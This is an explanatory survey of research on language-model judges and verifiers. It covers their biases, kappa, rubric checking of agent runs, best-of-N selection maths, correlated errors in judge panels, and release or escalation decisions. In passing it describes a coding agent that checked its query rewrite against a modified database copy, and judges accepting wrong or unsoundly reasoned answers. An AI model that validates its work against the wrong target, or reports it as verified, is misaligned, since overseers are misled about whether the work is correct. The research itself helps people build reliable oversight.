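### Judges that reason before the verdict

Many judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which lets them redo a calculation or compare parts of the answer first. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied what makes such judges succeed or fail. They had 15 models, from a 2-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o, answer 4,444 questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts. Each model then judged answers from all 15. The researchers measured a question's difficulty by the models' average success rate on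 it.

The judges accepted more correct answers when the questions were easier, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they accepted. Their written reasoning suggests why. A judge often solves the question itself and compares the results, so it may reject a correct answer if its own solution is wrong. When judges rejected correct answers to hard questions, their own solutions were wrong in 39.1% of cases.

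The generator's strength mainly affected how many wrong answers the judges accepted. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, but 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Wrong solutions from weak generators often contain contradictions or obvious slips, while those from strong generators tend to carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. Leniency towards a judge's own model family may explain part of the increase, but nearly all the judges showed the same trend.

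This trend can remove most of the benefit of checking. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of the correct answers from both a weak and a strong generator. If the weak generator is right half the time and the judge accepts 32% of its wrong answers, then 75% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 25 percentage points. If the strong generator is right 80% of the time and the judge accepts 83% of its wrong answers, then 82% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of only 2 points.

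Models that solved more questions were generally better judges too, but how much better depended on the difficulty of the questions. On questions of medium difficulty, judging accuracy rose steadily with solving ability. On hard mathematics questions, it levelled off at a balanced accuracy of about 65%, and on hard questions in the other subjects, it barely improved.

Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at filtering out wrong answers. GPT-4o had little advantage on very easy or very hard questions, or when the generator was strong. In these cases, neither judge raised the share of correct answers by more than about 10 percentage points, so the small judge could replace the large one mainly because neither helped much.

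A strong judge was more useful with a weaker generator. On one set of fairly easy mathematics questions, Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma 2 27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points. Judges have improved a lot since GPT-4o, but so have the generators they check.

### Using the whole range of scores

A judge that scores answers from 1 to 5 often gives two answers the same score even though it isn't equally sure of them. Before it writes a score, the model assigns a probability to every possible score token, and an ordinary judge keeps only the most probable one. In this example, both answers get a 5:

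| | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most probable score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Answer B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 | 4.2 |

The average separates the two answers because the judge gave B a higher chance of deserving only a 3. Kwok and colleagues use this average, and also average over repeated readings and over several criteria:

R(x, τ) = (1/CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) φ(v_g)

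Here x is the task and τ is the agent's run. The innermost sum is over the G score tokens, with the probability of each token v_g multiplied by its numerical value φ(v_g). The other sums are over K repeats and C criteria. For coding tasks, the criteria are that the run meets every requirement, its output has the expected form, and its logs show no signs of failure.

The researchers tested the method on runs from Terminal-Bench with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. When the judge kept only its most probable score, it gave both runs the same score in 27% of comparisons. The averaged scores never tied. Pairwise accuracy is how often the judge scores a successful run above a failed run on the same task, and each kind of averaging improved it:

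| What changed | Pairwise accuracy before | Pairwise accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Score tokens, from 1 to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Repeats, from 1 to 16 | 74.7% | about 77.5% |
| Criteria, from 1 to 3 | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

These gains overlap, since all three experiments end at about 78%. Using more tokens means less of the judge's assessment is lost to rounding, but it gives the judge no new information about a run.

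One pair of runs shows what happens to the ties. The task was to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In the successful run, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In the failed run, it checked its work against a modified copy of the database. Kwok and colleagues had the judge score this pair 100 times:

| Scoring method | Successful run higher | Tie | Failed run higher |
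|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Average over 5 tokens | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Average over 20 tokens | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Breaking the 88 ties by tossing a coin would have given about 56 right choices, so the averages contained extra information. But the ordinary judge never preferred the failed run, and a tie is a useful warning that the judge can't tell two runs apart. Averaging hides that warning unless the orchestrator also checks the size of the score difference.

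The method needs token probabilities, which GPT-5.5 and some other leading models don't expose. As a workaround, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the reasoning and passed it to Gemini 2.5 Flash for scoring. With one reading per pair, this combination was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own scores.

### Agreement beyond chance

Simple agreement with human labels, such as overall accuracy in TeamBench, can make a useless judge look good. If a person marks 80 of 100 answers as correct, a judge that accepts all 100 agrees with the person on 80. A more careful judge might accept 80 answers, including 70 the person marked correct, and reject 20, including 10 the person marked wrong. It would also agree on 80, but only its verdicts would help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

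Cohen's kappa tells these judges apart by correcting for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters gave their verdicts at random, in the same proportions as before. For the judge that accepts everything, pₑ is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8, so kappa is 0. For the careful judge, pₑ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. Perfect agreement gives 1. The Verifiers in TeamBench, which matched the grading script in 63% of runs, have a kappa of 0.32.

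Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured kappa for 21 judges from nine providers. They collected about 541,000 judgments using three benchmarks of paired answers. MT-Bench records which answer human experts preferred, JudgeBench records which answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one.

Across 21 judges, kappa on JudgeBench ranged from 0.271 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. MT-Bench barely separates the same judges, which all scored between 0.376 and 0.511. For example, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 scored 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench, but 0.309 and 0.606 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Close agreement with people's preferences on MT-Bench is therefore poor evidence that a judge can recognise a correct answer.

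Norman and colleagues also report that simple agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. They attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance can explain only part of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human labels 84.9% of the time and had a kappa of 0.511. MT-Bench has three labels (the first answer, the second, or a tie), so the researchers put chance agreement at about a third. At that rate, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77, while a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to only 67% agreement.

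Chance agreement explains only part of the gap between agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, and ties probably explain the rest. The agreement figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, whereas kappa appears to include them, so a judge that picks a winner in those cases lowers its kappa but not its agreement. Results on RewardBench, whose labels contain no ties, support this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement there was 95.6%, which would give a kappa of 0.91 if chance agreement were one half, close to the reported 0.898.

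The researchers switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of seven judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wherever the provider allowed it. These judges might do better with full reasoning.

### Position bias

A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first, or whichever comes second. Norman and colleagues measured this by showing each pair in both orders and calculating

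position bias = |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|

A fair judge has a position bias of 0, because each answer appears first exactly once. On MT-Bench, the bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, meaning Qwen chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time.

The researchers also repeated the judgements to measure how well each judge agreed with itself, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The table shows some of the results:

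| Judge | Kappa on JudgeBench | Agreement with itself | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.958 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.841 | 0.977 | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.606 | 0.932 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.578 | 0.988 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.289 | 0.992 | 0.192 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge in the study and also the most biased. A judge can be both, because one that always chose the first answer would agree with itself every time. Such a bias can be detected by swapping the answers but not by repeating the same prompt. After a swap, Qwen changed its preferred answer in 19% of the MT-Bench pairs and 37% of the JudgeBench pairs, compared with 4% and 2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

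Testing a judge with two identical answers can fail to reveal position bias. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B identical passages to compare 40 times, and it correctly called a tie every time. They then gave it 60 pairs of answers that were worded differently but met the same requirements on a checklist. It never called a tie, and in 58 of the 60 pairs it chose the same position after the answers were swapped, so its apparent preferences between equally good answers were almost entirely due to position.

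The standard remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and average the scores, or to treat a changed verdict as a tie. Norman and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which swapping raised judges' consistency from roughly 60% to 85%. Swapping doubles the number of calls. When there are many answers to compare, Kwok and colleagues use fewer calls by arranging the answers in a random ring and comparing each one with its neighbours, so that every answer appears once in each position.

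### Length and style

Early studies found that judges preferred longer answers, even when the extra text added nothing. Norman and colleagues tested for this bias on MT-Bench by correlating the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which suggests that length bias is a much smaller problem than it was in 2023.

However, the researchers used a single prompt for comparing answers, and they warn that other rubrics may give different results. The correlation also doesn't control for quality, so a judge could still favour padding when two answers are equally good, and averaging over pairs where one answer is clearly better could hide this.

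*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends penalising unnecessary length in the rubric or adjusting scores for length. It also warns that judges reward a confident, authoritative tone even when the content is wrong. This bias matters more when an assessor checks correctness, because a generator can write a false answer in the same tone as a true one.

### Self-preference

Many studies report that judges favour their own answers. The simplest measure is how often a judge picks its own answer over another model's, but a strong model may do so because its answer is better. Researchers therefore began to look only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse, and counted each vote for it as bias.

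Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a flaw in this measure too. If a judge answered a question badly, the question was probably hard for it, so it may be unsure which answer is better and vote for its own partly by chance. To separate uncertainty from favouritism, they replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and ran the comparison again. They counted as self-preference only the extra support the judge gave its own answer compared with the replacement.

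On the AlpacaEval benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance of being better, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. In repeats of four earlier studies with 16 models, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference those studies would have reported. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

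The remaining bias was substantial for some models. Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points on AlpacaEval. On the same benchmark, the three smallest Qwen2.5 models showed no bias, but in the larger ones it grew with size, from 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters to 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that having the judge reason step by step reduced the bias.

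Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, likewise found that more capable models often showed as much self-preference as weaker ones, or more. They collected answers to 100 questions from 20 models, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score each answer out of 10. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. They then measured how often each model chose its own answer from such a pair, and subtracted a baseline taken from pairs that contained none of its answers.

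This design avoids the cost of human labels but relies on two other judges to decide which answers are equal. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the threshold, so some of the pairs counted as equal probably weren't. People who sorted cases chosen to be difficult agreed with the method about 80% of the time.

Yang and colleagues had the judge compare answers on one dimension of quality at a time instead of giving an overall verdict, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Another remedy is to use a different model as the judge, preferably from another family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found signs that judges favour related models. Among models built on Qwen, 9 of the 12 scores for a judge's preference for a related model were positive.

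### Marking agents' work against a rubric

Judging a report or a coding run as a whole is difficult, so many systems split the task into separate criteria and ask a judge whether the work meets each one. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 such decisions. The research reports averaged about 7,000 tokens and the coding runs about 49,000. Two groups of people labelled every item independently, agreeing on 90.4% of them, and then resolved their disagreements. The table gives balanced accuracy:

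| Assessor | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Human average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges are about as accurate as people on this task. The benchmark leaves out criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, so judges may do worse on the rubrics companies write. Even at 90% accuracy, a judge that marks 20 criteria for one report would get about two wrong.

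Some errors came from accepting partial evidence. In an example based on a real case, a coding agent had a hidden instruction to keep passwords and keys secret and never to mention this rule. A user asked for a key, and the agent refused, citing the rule. The criterion was whether the agent had avoided revealing its instructions. The judge marked it as met because the agent had protected the key, even though the agent had disclosed the rule. In other cases, judges added requirements that the criterion didn't contain, such as a particular wording.

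A judge's overall accuracy can also hide a weak area. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% on criteria about an agent's planning but 72.1% on those about its tool use. Usami and colleagues found a larger gap in a quantised Qwen3.5 model that compared pairs of answers. The model passed their test overall, but with a strict prompt it chose the better answer in only 58 of 154 pairs that tested precise instruction-following. Developers therefore need to test a judge separately on each kind of criterion they plan to use it for.

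A stricter prompt, which is a common response to a lenient judge, can make the judge worse. When Peng and colleagues told judges to require explicit and complete evidence, balanced accuracy on coding runs rose by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B but fell by 9.2 points for Kimi K2.6. In a test by Usami and colleagues on 102 pairs of answers, Qwen2.5-32B chose the better answer in 82% of pairs with a neutral prompt but only 59% with a strict one. An earlier experiment with the same model suggests that the lost choices mostly become ties, so a strict prompt may raise the judge's threshold without making it better at telling good answers from bad ones.

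Asking the judge about one criterion at a time also helps. Putting several criteria in one call saves money, and Peng and colleagues found that it had little effect on accuracy for research reports. But on coding runs, every judge they tested lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call, often by more than 10 points. The evidence in a coding run is scattered over many commands and edits, so the judge has to search a long record for several things at once.

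Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements also improved accuracy, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. More votes from the same judge can't correct an error it makes every time. The main argument for using a panel is that different judges tend to make different errors. On average, the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding runs.

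## Choosing the best of several answers

A system can generate several answers to the same question and use an assessor to pick one. Researchers call this best-of-N selection. If the assessor accepts or rejects answers, the system submits one that it accepted. If the assessor gives scores, the system submits the highest-scoring answer.

Selection can make a cheap model competitive with an expensive one. Brown and colleagues had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct attempt the software issues in SWE-bench Lite. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt at each, and 56% when it had 250 attempts at each and only one had to succeed. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts per issue cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6%, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24.0%. The results for repeated attempts assume that the benchmark's own tests are available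 to pick out the working solution, but a developer fixing a new bug rarely has such tests.

### Coverage as the upper limit

Coverage is the chance that at least one of N sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.3, coverage is 30% for one answer, 83% for five and 97% for ten. No assessor can exceed these percentages, because it can only choose among the answers the generator wrote.

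Real assessors can fall far short of the limit. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers from Llama 3 8B to each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. Between 100 and 10,000 answers, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tried to select answers without an answer key, using majority voting, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The method that improved most over that range went from 40.5% to 41.4%. Iyengar reanalysed the same answers and reported an accuracy of about 43% for majority voting when coverage is 98%, which means that the system submitted a wrong answer on more than half of the problems even though it had a correct one available.

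Majority voting fails on these problems because the correct answer is rare. If 1% of 10,000 answers are correct and 20% share the same mistake, the mistake gets 2,000 votes and the correct answer gets 100. Drawing more answers makes that result more certain. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that a strong assessor can find correct answers that a vote would miss. The 2024 reward model was not strong enough to do this reliably.

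### The success formula

Iyengar derived an exact formula for how often selection succeeds. Let p be the chance that an answer is correct, t the true acceptance rate and f the false acceptance rate. Then each new answer has a probability a of being both correct and accepted, and a probability s of being accepted at all:

a = tp

s = a + f(1 − p)

Suppose the system checks answers one at a time and submits the first that the assessor accepts. To submit a correct answer on the third try, it must reject two answers and then accept a correct one, which has probability (1 − s)²a. Adding up the probabilities for all N tries gives a geometric series:

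success = a + (1 − s)a + … + (1 − s)^(N−1) a = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

The result is the same if the system draws all N answers first and picks an accepted one at random, since their order is random. The formula counts a question as failed if the assessor accepts none of the N answers.

The second factor is the chance that the assessor accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor, a/s, is the assessor's precision, and more tries do not change it. Success therefore cannot exceed a/s. With p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a is 0.27 and s is 0.41:

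| Answers drawn | Coverage | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27.0% |
| 2 | 51% | 42.9% |
| 5 | 83% | 61.1% |
| 10 | 97% | 65.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 65.9% |

When the system generates only one answer, checking it makes the result slightly worse, because the assessor rejects a tenth of the correct answers and the system has no other to submit. With ten answers, the success rate is close to its maximum, but coverage is more than 30 points higher.

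False acceptances matter more than false rejections when the system can draw many answers. Accepting every correct answer would raise this assessor's ceiling from 66% to 68%, whereas accepting half as many wrong ones would raise it to 79%. A sound proof checker has f = 0, so its ceiling is 100%, provided the formal statement is the right one. If it rejects a correct answer, the system only has to try again. With t still at 0.9, ten tries would succeed 96% of the time.

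### Why later acceptances are less reliable

The simple formula assumes every question has the same p, but questions differ in difficulty. Llama 3 8B solves the average MATH problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. Iyengar calculates from the measured success rates that ten tries give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

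Uneven difficulty also affects the accepted answers. Keep the acceptance rates at 90% and 20%, but suppose the generator answers half the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half only 5% of the time. An answer that the assessor accepts on the first try is right 80% of the time. If the first acceptance comes on the fifth try, the answer is right only 20% of the time, because the system has already submitted answers to nearly all the easy questions. For 100 questions, the expected results are:

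| Tries allowed | Right answers submitted | Wrong answers submitted | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 11 | 32 |
| 2 | 51 | 18 | 33 |
| 3 | 54 | 24 | 30 |
| 5 | 56 | 31 | 25 |
| 10 | 58 | 39 | 19 |

Going from two tries to ten adds 7 right answers and 21 wrong ones. The maximum is 58%, whereas the simple formula would give 80% for the average p of 47.5%. If a wrong answer did five times as much harm as a right one did good, even a single try would do more harm than good on average.

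Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real code. They used the original tests from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, as the assessor. They then used HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests, to check whether the accepted programs were really correct. A correct program scored 1 point, a wrong program that passed the original tests lost a fixed number of points, and a problem with no passing program scored 0. With a penalty of 4 points, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison, even though the calculation ignored the computing needed for extra tries. With a high enough penalty, the best number of tries was zero.

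The best number of tries varied between models. As the number of tries grew, accepted programs from Llama 3.1 70B became much less reliable. Reliability declined more gradually for Code Llama, so more tries were worthwhile for that model when penalties were low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

The ceiling also limits how far retries can make up for a weak generator. If a strong model's first-try accuracy is higher than the fraction of a weak model's test-passing programs that are correct, the weak model can't catch up, however many times it retries. This was true of several of the weaker models compared with GPT-4o on HumanEval.

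Iyengar reports a seemingly opposite result on the same benchmark. Only 1.5% of the wrong programs written by the weak model Vicuna-7B passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o. The two findings can both be true because Stroebl and colleagues compared the share of accepted programs that were wrong, and a strong model writes fewer wrong programs.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured the decline in mathematics. Qwen3-8B answered each question up to eight times, and the assessor accepted any solution whose final answer matched a reference. The researchers grouped the questions by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution. Three mathematicians with PhDs then reviewed 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group they came from. Two language models reviewed 1,000 per group. The table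 gives the share of accepted solutions that each reviewer considered wrong:

| Reviewer | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% probably isn't. Every accepted solution matched the reference answer, so most of the ones the mathematicians rejected probably had the right final answer but unsound reasoning. These percentages therefore overstate the problem for a user who needs only the final number, but the unsound reasoning would mislead a student who wants to learn the method.

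Brown and colleagues found far less unsound reasoning in an earlier check. They read 105 Llama 3 8B solutions that reached the reference answer on grade-school problems, and found valid reasoning in 96. Even on problems the model solved at most 10% of the time, only 1 of 15 solutions had invalid reasoning, and another 3 came from a problem with a wrong reference answer. The easier problems may explain much of the difference, and the two groups of reviewers may also have applied different standards.

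### Choosing the highest score

When a system submits the highest-scoring of N answers, the winning score moves towards the top of the assessor's range as N grows. The system's success rate therefore approaches the precision of the top-scoring answers instead of the average precision of all accepted answers. This helps only if the assessor's most confident verdicts are also its most accurate.

Iyengar compared picking the top-scoring answer with picking among answers that judges accepted, using answers from Llama 3.1 70B. The scores came from Weaver, which combines many weak assessors. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, picking the top score succeeded 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for picking among accepted answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, picking the top score succeeded about 43% of the time, while picking among answers that a single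 judge accepted succeeded 46% to 49% of the time.

Developers can miss a weak selector if they check only how well its scores match reference scores overall. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference ratings of quality, which sounds respectable. To see what this was worth, Landesberg calculated

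recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

where each term is the average reference rating of the response chosen that way. Recovery was 21%, so the judge captured about a fifth of the possible improvement over choosing at random.

Both sets of scores varied mostly between prompts. Some prompts led to poor responses from every model, and GPT-5 gave those responses low scores, which raised the overall correlation. But best-of-N selection depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt, where the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, and it gave tied scores to 67% of the pairs it had to separate.

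Asking GPT-5 to compare two responses directly worked much better than having it score them separately. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21% to 61%, although 500 easy pairs with a deliberately unhelpful response inflated both recovery figures. The gains were less consistent when GPT-5 had to choose among four responses. GPT-5 could still tell most of the tied responses apart, since it chose correctly in 78.5% of the pairs that its separate scores had tied but the reference had not.

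### Panels of judges

In a panel, several judges assess the same answer and the majority vote decides. This looks promising because Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16% to 21%. Even these judges were not independent, though, since judges that are each wrong about 7% of the time would share only about 7% of their errors by chance.

How much a panel helps depends on which answers fool which judges. The table returns to the example with p = 0.3, in which one judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. In the last two rows, 90% of correct answers convince every judge and the rest convince none:

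| Panel | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 20% | 66% |
| Three judges with independent errors | 97% | 10% | 80% |
| Any number of judges that always agree | 90% | 20% | 66% |
| Very many judges, two-thirds of which are fooled by the same 30% of wrong answers | 90% | 30% | 56% |

In the last case, each judge accepts only 20% of wrong answers, but the majority accepts all of the 30% that fool two-thirds of the panel. Iyengar gives the exact condition for this kind of loss. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true and false acceptance rates with one vote, and Tₖ and Fₖ the rates for the majority of k votes. The panel lowers the ceiling if

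Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

that is, if voting multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones. An increase in false acceptances alone isn't enough, because true acceptances may increase even more.

Iyengar tested the condition with eight language-model judges, sending each vote to one of them at random. On MATH-500, going from one vote to nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% (a factor of 1.052) and for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% (a factor of 1.026). Nine votes lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems but barely changed the average ceiling. On GPQA, nine votes multiplied the acceptance rate for wrong answers by 0.75 and for correct answers by 1.07. With 64 answers to choose from, the extra votes raised success by 4.8 percentage points.

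The judges did badly on MATH-500 because they accepted many of the same mistakes. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If each judge had independently accepted half of the wrong answers, only about 15% would have been accepted by that many.

Judges from different companies also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence implies, contradicts or leaves open another. The reference label for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with

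effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18. At that correlation, no panel could exceed about 2.6 effective votes, however many judges it had.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, but it would have been right on about 94% if the judges' errors had been independent. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected with independent errors, and their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected with independent errors, even when the method had access to the correct labels.

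Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the people, since Kohli deliberately included many items that the people had disagreed on. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on the paired answers in RewardBench. On two other sets of language questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on one set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another, so a developer needs labelled examples to identify it. Without them, a panel gives some protection against picking a poor judge.

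Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one of these models graded the others' answers, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

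Changing the type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with "decision models", which resemble classifiers and return a probability for each permitted verdict without writing text. The two types tended to make the same errors. Sending a decision model's uncertain verdicts to a language model gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the thresholds were chosen in hindsight.

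Repeated votes from one model are even less independent. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, estimated error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from the same Qwen3 judge. The smallest judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because it was wrong more often than right, adding independent votes would have lowered its accuracy, so these figures mainly show how little repetition changed its verdicts.

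### Deciding how many answers to draw

The best number of answers depends on the generator, the assessor and the cost of each call, so Iyengar recommends measuring them in a small pilot with labelled questions. The proposed method, SPLIT, typically draws 8 to 64 answers to each pilot question. It estimates how difficulty varies, how often the assessor makes each kind of error, and how strongly errors are correlated. It then uses the success formula to compare ways of spending the budget.

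On questions outside the pilot, the best version of SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, depending on the task. Every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points on at least one task. For example, always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, because a small budget did not cover even one of its answers. Using nine judge votes was never the best choice.

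How strict the assessor should be also depends on the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding agent solved 32.5% of the software issues with one attempt and no assessor. Rejecting every solution the assessor scored below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because some correct solutions were rejected and the system had no others to choose from. SPLIT used no assessor for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

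Drawing answers from two different generators can raise coverage, but the gain is limited because generators tend to fail on the same questions. Llama 3 8B's success rates on individual MATH problems correlated at 0.80 with Gemma 7B's. Mixing the two models added 1.6 points to coverage, compared with about 5 if their failures had been independent. Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 26 were not solved by any of 175 submitted systems.

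A pilot is useful only if it resembles the deployed system. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from the smaller 8B model. After Iyengar adjusted the thresholds so that correct answers from both models passed at the same rate, only 9 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the 70B model. A developer who upgrades the generator therefore needs to reset the threshold.

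Small tests also can't identify the best number of answers precisely. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied how accuracy changes with the number of answers in 185 sets of scored answers. The median curve came within about 3 percentage points of its best value by ten answers. Measuring accuracy to within 3 points for every number of answers from 1 to 64 takes 192,000 generated answers on a 100-question test with a standard method, and 79,133 with their more efficient one. If a curve from a much smaller experiment peaks at 40 answers, the peak may be noise, and ten answers may do almost as well.

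## Releasing, withholding or escalating an answer

A customer-service chatbot usually drafts one reply at a time, so its assessor cannot choose among several. The orchestrator has to release the reply, withhold it, or escalate the question to a stronger model or a person. The answer rate is the share of questions for which the system releases an answer, and the error rate is the share of released answers that are wrong (one minus the precision). A stricter assessor usually lowers both, so developers have to decide how many answers they will give up to avoid each error.

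### What happens to 1,000 answers

Suppose an assessor accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the system withholds whatever it rejects. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers from a generator that gets 800 right and from a better one that gets 980 right:

| | 800 correct | 980 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers released | 720 | 882 |
| Wrong answers released | 40 | 4 |
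| Correct answers withheld | 80 | 98 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 160 | 16 |
| Answer rate | 76.0% | 88.6% |
| Released answers that are right | 94.7% | 99.5% |

With the weaker generator, the assessor cuts the error rate from 20% to 5.3%, and two-thirds of the answers it rejects are wrong. With the better generator, 98 of the 114 rejected answers are right. The assessor accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates in both columns, but the better generator produces few wrong answers to catch and many right answers to reject by mistake. For this assessor, most rejections are false alarms once the generator is right more than 89% of the time.

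The real figures for a strong generator may be worse, because Zhou and colleagues found that judges accept more of a strong generator's wrong answers than of a weak one's. If the assessor accepted half of the 20 errors in the second column, the system would withhold 98 correct answers to stop 10 wrong ones.

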